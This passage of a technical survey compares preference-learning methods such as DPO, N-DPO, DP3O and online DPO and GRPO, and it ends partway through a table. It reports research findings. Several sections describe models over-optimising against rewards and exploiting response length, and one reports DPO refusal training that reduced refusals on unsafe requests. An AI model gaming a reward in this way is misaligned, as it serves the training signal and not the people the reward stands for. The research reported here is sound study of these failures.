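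The condition that the policy can represent $\pi^*$ fails because a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible combinations of prompt and response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can cause harm even with unlimited, noise-free data. In its example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C.

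DPO raises $\theta$ to make A more likely than C. In this policy, that necessarily makes B, the best response, less likely. With $\beta=10$, the average true reward falls from 2.00 to about 1.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$ and reach about 2.02. The policy is an extreme simplification, and the example is not evidence of how often large models behave this way. But it shows that collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not necessarily help.

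*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy if the reward model can express the true reward and the policy can express the optimum. Otherwise their results can differ.

### Why a preferred response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. A response's log-ratio is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. The table shows the loss calculation for one pair with $\beta=0.1$.

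| | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | $\beta$ × gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Outcome 1 | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Outcome 2 | −5 | −15 | 1.0 | 0.31 |

In outcome 1, the chosen response has become about 7 times as likely as before and the rejected one a twentieth as likely, which is what most people would expect from preference training. In outcome 2, the chosen response has fallen to about 1/150 of its old probability, but the loss is lower because the rejected response has fallen much further. The lost probability must go to other responses, which may not appear in the data.

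A low loss does not even mean that the trained model prefers the chosen response. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response was 20 higher than for the chosen one. After outcome 2 it is still 10 higher, so the rejected response is about 22,000 times as likely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* and point out that DPO rewards improvement over the reference model. With unlimited Bradley–Terry data and a flexible enough policy, DPO and RLHF still reach the same $\pi^*$, even if the KL penalty leaves the rejected response more likely. The paper's conclusion that the two methods pursue the same objective only if the best RLHF policy already prefers every chosen response is therefore too strong.

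Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the pattern in outcome 2 "likelihood displacement". They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls. They call the displacement benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

They produced both kinds in a small experiment. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model replied with a single token to show whether it agreed. After SFT, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time and averaged the results over ten prompts. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was harmless because most of the tokens that gained notable probability were variants such as lower-case "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never",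 the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

This happens because a model chooses tokens by comparing an internal vector with a stored vector for each token, and a closer match gives a higher probability. In this experiment, DPO moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the remainder can point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

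Longer responses bring in another factor, the internal vectors that the model computes along the way. Let $H_c$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $H_r$ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\|H_c\|^2$$

A higher score means that, for this model, the two responses are more alike. To test the measure, the researchers ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The groups had different scores, and the probability of the chosen responses always fell more in groups with higher scores. The number of characters or words that differed between the two responses did not predict the size of the fall.

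Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, connect displacement to the lack of a KL penalty on unseen responses. They prove that the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective that penalises departures from the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward, the best policies for that objective reduce the probability of every response in the dataset, including the chosen ones, to at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability.

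Their loss, SquaredPO, replaces KL divergence with a measure that does not favour such a cut. In their tests, it reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. So displacement may do little harm to ordinary summaries and chat answers, where many responses are acceptable.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement matters more when the alternatives to a chosen response are dangerous. Razin and colleagues tested this by training Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. Both models had been through post-training and already refused most such requests.

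For each prompt, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or an answer. Refusals were preferred to answers, and if both responses were of the same kind, a reward model was used to choose between them. The researchers ran DPO on 85% of the prompts and held back the rest for testing. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the training aimed only to increase refusals.

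The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the held-back prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses had been refusals, so the training marked one refusal as better than the other. This is the "No" and "Never" problem with longer text. Lowering the probability of the worse refusal also lowered the probability of the better one, and some of that probability went to answers that complied with the request.

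Razin and colleagues propose removing pairs whose two responses are too similar. When they ran DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose above their starting levels. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses also prevented refusal rates from dropping, but raised them by less. DPO also worked on a separate set of responses from a varied group of models, labeled by human raters.

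The filter requires a developer to discard at least 85% of this data, because keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again. That loss is acceptable when the model can easily generate more responses and an automatic judge can label them, but it is much more serious when people have written or ranked each pair. The experiment also used small models and a narrow dataset, and both responses in each pair came from the same model. A developer who pairs refusals with harmful answers would be less likely to see refusals fall.

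Some later work tries to keep the similar pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that these pairs still carry useful information and proposes MixDPO, which accounts for the difficulty of each pair during training. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, MixDPO outperformed two earlier methods that add a term to the DPO loss to keep chosen responses likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses such pairs as evidence about which way to change the model instead of optimising the DPO loss on them directly. It still calls displacement a critical issue for methods of this type.

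### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judgement and trained a second to imitate it. When they optimised hard against the second model, the score from the first eventually fell.

The 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of $\beta$ and measured quality by having GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved further from the reference model, quality first rose and then fell.

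With a small $\beta$, which lets the policy move far from the reference model, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked after a quarter of the data and got worse for the rest of the pass. The 1-billion-parameter model moved further and got worse almost immediately. IPO, which sets a fixed target for the gap between the two log-ratios, was less prone to this decline than the other methods.

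Gao and colleagues had described over-optimisation in RLHF with a simple curve, and the same curve fitted the results for DPO:

$$\text{quality}\approx d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and data. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

These results make it harder to know when to stop training. Among DPO models, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was closely related to the quality of the summaries. So developers have to generate responses from several checkpoints and compare them, which offsets a little of the computation DPO saves by not generating text during training.

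The causes differ from those in RLHF, where the reward model mis-scores policy responses that are unlike its training data and the policy then trains on those scores. DPO never scores new responses during training, but its loss leaves unseen responses largely unconstrained. Because the implicit reward is part of the policy itself, any error in it directly changes the model's output. To check this, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference between two short sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

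Moderate displacement is compatible with a better model. When the reference model has just had SFT on the chosen responses, they are typical of what it writes, so almost any movement away from it will make them less likely on average. In the same study's experiments, the quality of the summaries improved as the chosen responses began to lose probability and declined only after they had lost more.

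### The bias towards long answers

Length is one of the easiest features for DPO to over-optimise. If people tend to prefer the longer of two responses, a model can lower its loss by favouring length in general. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work by Park and others in which DPO models kept writing longer responses as training went on, while their win rates stopped improving.

The loss makes this easy because a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, the log-ratio of a 100-token response rises by 1 and that of a 500-token response rises by 5. A tiny change to every token can therefore create a large difference in log-ratio between a long response and a short one.

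To see how much the models relied on response length, Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length alone predicted the implicit reward of new responses. Length predicted the reward best for the smallest model and for runs that stayed close to the reference model. The researchers suggest that a model with little room to change learns the simplest pattern in the data first.

They also tried a penalty for length. It improved length-corrected win rates, but the models still over-optimised, possibly more than before. Among runs that stayed close to the reference model, those with the penalty did worse than those without it. DPO can therefore exaggerate other features besides length.

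The choice of judge can hide the bias. In the original 2023 experiments, GPT-4 chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did when the prompt simply asked for the better summary. For their main results, Rafailov and colleagues used a prompt that also asked for concision, because GPT-4's judgements then agreed better with human judgements overall.

### Holding the pair's total probability steady

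Many later losses are meant to correct flaws in DPO. One, N-DPO, addresses displacement by discouraging updates that lower the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) introduces it with a model that has three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The data contain one comparison, in which B is better than A.

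Suppose training makes B twice as likely as A. The model could do this with probabilities of 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.7 for C. It could also do it with about 0.23, 0.47 and 0.3. The DPO loss is the same for both, because B is twice as likely as A in each. But in the first case most of the probability has gone to C, about which the data say nothing. N-DPO adds a penalty that favours the second case:

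$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)^2,\qquad \bar\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

The penalty is zero when the total for the pair is the same as under the reference model. The setting $\lambda$ controls the penalty's strength, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Without the exponent, the probability of a response several hundred tokens long would be so small that minor changes would dominate the penalty. N-DPO makes the same length adjustment in the main DPO loss, which also weakens the incentive to write long answers.

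Im and colleagues looked at where displacement occurs within a response. After DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest log-ratio in a response was typically around −10, so a single token can account for a drop like the one in outcome 2. When the pair's total falls, the gradient of the penalty is largest for the least likely tokens, so the penalty acts mainly on these outliers. In training on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses kept roughly their original probability.

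For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues report a relative gain of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests. Scores on general benchmarks improved by more than 9%. Outliers may also explain why DPO often works despite displacement, because a few tokens can greatly reduce the probability of a whole response while the model's other predictions hardly change.

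The penalty only partly replaces the missing constraint on unseen responses. In the three-response example, fixing the total probability of A and B also fixes the probability of C. A real model has an enormous number of other responses, and probability can still move among them. Adjusting for length weakens the constraint further, because the adjusted values are per-token averages that do not add up to 1 over all responses. N-DPO also adds a setting, $\lambda$, for the developer to choose, but it keeps DPO's single offline run and needs no extra model.

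## Whether training on fixed preference data matches online reinforcement learning

Losses such as N-DPO correct flaws in DPO but still train on a fixed dataset. Most direct comparisons favour online methods such as PPO and GRPO, but these methods differ from DPO in several ways at once. Experiments that change one thing at a time suggest that how recently the responses were generated matters more than the choice of loss.

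### The 2024 comparisons

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) compared DPO and PPO starting from the same models. On HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between assistant answers, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, and judged the rest ties. The difference was much larger on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. After SFT, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while DPO reduced it to zero and produced a model that wrote many meaningless code fragments.

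The programming result does not cleanly compare the two algorithms, because they trained on different data. DPO used correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, while PPO used test results for programs the model had just written. PPO also needed careful tuning. On the introductory problems of another programming benchmark, APPS, a basic version of PPO cut the success rate of the same Code Llama model from 38.6% to 18.0%. Adding normalised advantages, larger batches and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, even the tuned version did slightly worse than SFT.

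In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) matched the data more closely by training the DPO policy and PPO's reward model on the same preference pairs. Both started from Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model. Over five datasets and 11 benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO training made the model much less safe. The choice of dataset mattered more than the algorithm, with DPO's average score ranging from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets.

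In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) also removed the difference in algorithm by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training, so only the source of the responses differed. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled the offline data. The online runs used a smaller preference model trained on those labels.

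The researchers compared 770-million-parameter policies that had moved equally far from the SFT model, as measured by KL divergence. Online training generally gave better results at a given distance, and its best policies beat the best offline ones on all four datasets, even though the researchers tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs. The comparison did not control for compute, and online training uses more of it.

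### How often the policy needs fresh responses

Training can also fall between fully offline and fully online. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept one copy of the model for generating responses and another for training. Every $s$ weight updates, they copied the trained weights into the generating model. Training is fully online when $s=1$. When $s=\infty$, the starting model generates all the responses, so training is offline. They call the settings in between semi-online.

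All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. For mathematics, a program called Math-Verify compared the model's final answer with the known one, and DPO trained on one correct and one incorrect response to each problem. For everyday requests, the existing reward model Athene-RM-8B scored several responses, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. GRPO used the same program and reward model.

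The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Math500, a set of competition problems, and scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o judged answers to user requests. The Math500 scores come from models trained on mathematics, and the other scores come from separate models trained on everyday requests.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
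| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | unstable | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, $s=1$ | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On Math500, online DPO scored 5 points higher than offline DPO but less than 1 point higher than GRPO, which is within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 23 points higher than offline DPO and 4 points higher than GRPO. On Arena-Hard, GRPO scored 4 points higher than online DPO with GPT-4o as the judge, but 5 points lower with an older version of GPT-4. Offline DPO scored far below both methods with either judge.

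The responses did not have to come from the latest weights. In the mathematics runs, each update used 64 problems, so with $s=100$ the model worked through 6,400 problems before the copy that generated responses changed. It still scored as well as the fully online model. The everyday requests needed more frequent copying, partly because there were only 1,000 of them and 32 updates covered the whole set.

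A longer interval makes the work easier to schedule because the generating model can produce all the responses for the next $s$ updates in parallel, without waiting for new weights. This could reduce the kind of idle time that Morrison and colleagues measured for Olmo 3. DPO also needs less memory for each update because it uses two responses per prompt, while the GRPO runs used eight.

But online DPO loses much of what made the original method simple. It must generate text throughout training, and it needs a reward model or a checking program to label that text. In the runs on everyday requests, it used a policy, a reference model and a reward model, the same three models as GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues downloaded their reward model, so their stages do not include training one.

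The main difference between the offline and online runs was that the offline responses grew out of date as the model trained. The offline runs chose their pairs with the same program and reward model that the online runs used, and their responses came from the starting model itself. So neither the lack of a reward model nor learning from another model's writing explains why the offline models fell behind.

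Online DPO was also harder to keep stable. In the mathematics runs, responses could become extremely short and less accurate unless the researchers updated the reference model along with the generating model. In the other runs, responses grew longer because the reward model scored longer responses higher, so Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward.

Fresh responses did not help with skills that the reward left out. Online DPO on everyday requests alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. The researchers then tried three ways of training on both kinds of task:

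| Order of training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then everyday requests | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both in one run | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

The single run almost matched the mathematics-only model on Math500, and it beat the model trained only on everyday requests in the other two tests. Here one stage could replace two without losing either skill, although training in sequence gave the best scores on everyday requests. These experiments all used one 8-billion-parameter model, and the best interval may differ for other models.

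### Data coverage and the order of the responses

One explanation for the gap is that the DPO loss does little to constrain responses outside the fixed dataset. Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach every policy that minimises the DPO loss.

To test whether coverage was enough, Tang and colleagues saved every response from an online run, along with its label, and trained a new policy on this data offline. They shuffled the data first, because training in the original order would have repeated the online policy's updates exactly. The offline run had the same coverage as the online run, but on three of the four datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, from Chatbot Arena, it came much closer to the online result.

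So the order of the responses matters as well as their variety. After shuffling, the policy may be trained on corrections for mistakes it no longer makes, or on comparisons between responses it would rarely produce. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which is consistent with the good results of semi-online DPO.

Tang and colleagues generated a new dataset with the final online policy, which wrote much better responses than the original data contained. Offline training on this dataset improved the SFT model only slightly. Data close to what the SFT model itself would write did help. Someone training offline may therefore gain more from comparing the starting model's own responses than from getting better ones elsewhere.

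The safety experiments by Xu and colleagues support the same conclusion. After DPO on a public safety dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Running SFT on the dataset's safe responses first, which brought the starting model closer to the data, raised the rate after DPO to 71.8%. Xu and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, in which the current model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO runs again. After four rounds, 99.9% of answers were safe, compared with 99.5% for PPO, but the PPO model's answers were considerably more helpful.

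### Whether judging is easier than writing

It is still puzzling that new responses help when their labels come from a reward model trained on the original preference pairs. No person has judged the new responses, so they contain no new information about human preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that training through a reward model gives the same result as training the policy directly on the preference pairs if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

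They then tested for the gap in an experiment designed to approximate those conditions. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO both offline and online. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy, was trained on the same data and had one extra layer to produce a score. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model selected the best and worst as a pair.

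Online DPO still did better, by 10 to 12 percentage points in one series of tests with datasets of different sizes. The number of updates did not explain the result, because the online and offline runs that started from the SFT model had the same number. A round of online DPO with no new human labels also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

Swamy and colleagues propose that online reinforcement learning has an advantage because judging a summary is easier than writing one. Recognising a good summary may require only a fairly simple rule, which a model can learn from limited data, while writing one requires a long series of good choices. Online reinforcement learning first trains a reward model to learn the simple rule, then searches only among policies that are best according to some simple rule. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the training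 pairs but write badly. With unlimited preference data, the advantage should disappear.

Several results support the idea. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries about as well as one of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly improved the results. This counts against the alternative explanation that extra samples make the optimisation easier.

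The researchers also created two tasks in which judging should be no easier than writing. In the first, the summaries had only two words, so there was little to plan, and online training added at most about 1 percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Judging well on this task requires the reference text, and copying that text earns the top score, so writing well requires the same information. Online training brought no improvement on this second task.

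Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, cast doubt on part of this explanation. They turned the same language model into both an explicit reward model, as in classic RLHF, and an implicit one, which scores responses by DPO's implicit reward. Earlier studies had found implicit reward models less accurate on new data than explicit ones. A natural explanation is that training an implicit reward model also trains the policy to write good responses, which is harder than judging them.

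Razin and colleagues prove that accurate judging does not require this. An implicit reward model can score every correct response at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one even if

$$\pi_\theta(\text{correct}\mid x)\;\le\;e^{\delta/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

For example, if $\delta$ equals $\beta$, the factor is about 2.7. A model that originally produced a correct answer once in a billion attempts could learn to judge answers perfectly and still produce a correct one fewer than three times in a billion.

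They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained as an implicit judge distinguished correct from incorrect routes in 99.3% of new cases but never produced a correct route itself. The explicit version distinguished them in 98.0% of cases.

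They instead identify reliance on particular words as the cause. An explicit reward model scores an internal representation, which may be similar for two answers with the same meaning. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the exact tokens, so raising it for one answer can leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it.

The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit models were usually less accurate when the test responses were paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both types, the implicit models did as well or better. An explicit reward model may therefore offer less of an advantage when the subject changes than when the wording does.

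These findings undermine one part of Swamy and colleagues' argument, that a separate reward model is more accurate because the policy has the harder job of learning to write. They don't explain why the online advantage vanished in two tasks. However, the ROUGE-L result fits both accounts, because that reward depends on exact words and a method that relies on exact words would not be at a disadvantage.

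Ranking responses accurately does not make a policy write better ones either. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline policies ranked 60–70% of the original pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly and still wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, those that ranked pairs more accurately did not reliably write better responses. The online policy benefits from an accurate separate judge that labels its new responses, but even that judge became less accurate as the policy moved away from the judge's training data.

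### Learning from a reward model without new responses

If a separate reward model is the better judge, an offline method might be able to use its judgements without generating anything. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, propose a method of this kind called DP3O. It first trains an explicit preference model on the fixed dataset. That model then estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response in each pair really is better, and DPO trains towards a mixture of this estimate and the original label:

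$$t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p,\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[t\log p_\theta+(1-t)\log(1-p_\theta)\big]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the policy's preference probability, computed from the difference between its implicit rewards for the two responses. $\alpha$ sets the weight of the original label, and $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary DPO. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the preference model gives the chosen response a 70% chance of being better, the target is 0.85. The policy reaches this target when the chosen response's implicit reward is about 1.7 higher than the rejected one's. With ordinary DPO the target is 1, which the policy cannot reach with any finite reward difference.

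The comparison used Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters, the HH-RLHF dataset, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model to determine which responses were better. Each win rate is the average of two rates, one against the starting model's responses and one against the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Average win rate | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 |
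| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 |

DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO and closed half of the gap between ordinary and iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues say DP3O and iterative DPO perform comparably, but iterative DPO had a clear lead in this test. The result suggests that better labels explain part of the advantage of iterative training and new responses explain much of the rest. This agrees with experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, in which an offline policy trained on a reward model's choices still fell well behind.

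The preference model's form also affected DP3O, which did worse when an implicit reward model supplied the probabilities. In a separate test with randomly flipped labels, the implicit version memorised the labels completely, while the explicit version did no better than guessing. The explicit version's inability to memorise is an advantage because real preference data contain many accidental or mistaken labels.

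DP3O did better than iterative DPO when the labels were very noisy. With 30% of the labels flipped, its average win rate was 59.6%, compared with 54.4% for iterative DPO. With 45% flipped, it was 39.9%, compared with 11.3%. Iterative DPO treats its preference model's choices as certain, so a poor preference model can make the policy worse with every round. DP3O keeps the preference model's uncertainty and trains only on the original responses.

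The gains were smaller with stronger models trained on UltraFeedback. DP3O raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B. DP3O also requires training a separate preference model, the stage that DPO was designed to remove. Unlike RLHF, it doesn't generate responses during training, but it needs just as many training runs.

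### A research agent trained offline

Avoiding new rollouts saves the most time and money when each one uses slow or expensive tools. A research agent, for example, searches the web over many steps to answer a difficult question. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO for fifty updates cost about $350 in search fees, and that each update took 20 to 30 minutes.

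They trained an agent, OffSeeker, entirely offline. They started with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and used SFT to train it on 33,000 records of successful research by stronger models. The SFT model then attempted a set of tasks several times each. A language model scored the attempts, and the researchers paired the two best attempts at each task with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 preference pairs for DPO. The table compares the results with those of WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size whose training included online reinforcement learning.

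| Benchmark | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp (Chinese) | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp (English) | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent did better on three of the six benchmarks. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure facts online, OffSeeker slightly outscored WebSailor-32B, an agent four times its size. These results are good evidence that a small team can build a competitive agent without online training, but weaker evidence for DPO, because SFT had already made the scores competitive before DPO added 1.0 to 3.9 points.

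Offline training also has costs. Zhou and colleagues put search fees during offline training at zero, but producing the research that the agent imitates takes tool calls, an average of 11 per task. For 33,000 records, that is about 370,000 calls, which would cost around $370 at the same price if they were all searches. This is about as much as the 50 GRPO updates cost, though far less than the $2,900 or more that Zhou and colleagues estimate for WebExplorer's full online run.

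Results for other agents make it hard to conclude that online training is unnecessary. Reinforcement learning raised the SFT version of the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese BrowseComp and from 66.0 to 74.1 on GAIA. The smaller DeepDive-9B's score on the Chinese BrowseComp fell from 15.7 to 15.1. These agents differ in size, data and training methods, so their results cannot show how much OffSeeker would have gained from online training. Zhou and colleagues did not do a full online run from OffSeeker's SFT checkpoint, which would have been the most direct comparison with DPO.

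## Supervised fine-tuning alone, and one loss for instructions and preferences

SFT brought OffSeeker close to its final scores, and DPO then added a few points. Some developers stop after SFT, while others train on preference pairs and example answers in the same run, with one combined loss. SFT alone gets its best results when judges compare chat answers, and does much worse on tests of reasoning. Combined losses have matched or beaten separate stages in several experiments, all with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

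### LIMA and its thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how little SFT data a strong base model needs. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, with no preference training or reinforcement learning afterwards. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts, but answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant.

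Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a model fine-tuned from the same LLaMA checkpoint on 52,000 examples.

The percentages count ties in LIMA's favour. GPT-4, Bard and DaVinci003 also had different base models from LIMA, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of RLHF. A direct test would have added preference training to LIMA and measured the change.

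Experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA suggested that quality and variety mattered more than quantity. Filtering the training answers for quality raised the average rating ChatGPT gave the model's replies by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many examples brought no improvement. Adding just 30 example conversations to LIMA's training set raised its share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45% to 76%. The training set also had 13 examples of refusing harmful requests, but LIMA responded safely to only six of ten test prompts with malicious intent.

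Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" to explain why so few examples were enough. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use when interacting with people.

### Prompting an untuned model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared Llama-2-7B with its post-trained chat version in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. For each token in the chat model's answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked that token. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the others were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of safety warnings.

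This measure overstates how similar the two models are in use, because the base model was always continuing text that the chat model had written. The models disagree on only a few tokens, but these include the opening words, which can determine whether a base model answers the question at all.

The researchers then tried to supply the missing style without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts a general description of a good assistant and three worked examples in front of each request, 1,011 tokens in total. OpenAI models rated the answers to 1,000 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, while its developer's SFT version scored 4.44. Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for its RLHF version. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored 4.33, below the 4.47 of its RLHF version. Lin and colleagues still said that coding, mathematics and agent tasks might need training.

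Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores the answers to a question and a follow-up out of 10. The table shows five of their nine pairs of models.

| Model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: post-trained | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
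| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
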